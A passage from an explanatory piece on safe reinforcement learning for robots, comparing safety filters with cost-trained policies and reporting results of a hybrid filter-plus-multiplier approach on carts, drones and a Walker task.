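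Contact creates a similar problem. The learned model predicted foot strikes poorly, and on Walker both cost-trained methods earned higher returns with fewer violations than the filter. For such robots, a learned filter may be a better way to keep safety separate from the task, but its guarantees are weaker than those of a filter with a reliable model.

Many machines have both kinds of limits, and the two approaches can work together. A filter can enforce the limits that an engineer can express and predict, while the policy learns to stay within the rest through a multiplier. Kushwaha and Biron trained 30 policies this way on the carts and drones. Violations averaged zero on each of the six tasks in the main test, and all 30 policies were certified for the encoded limits without a safety margin. Returns were only 0 to 9 points lower than with the filter alone.
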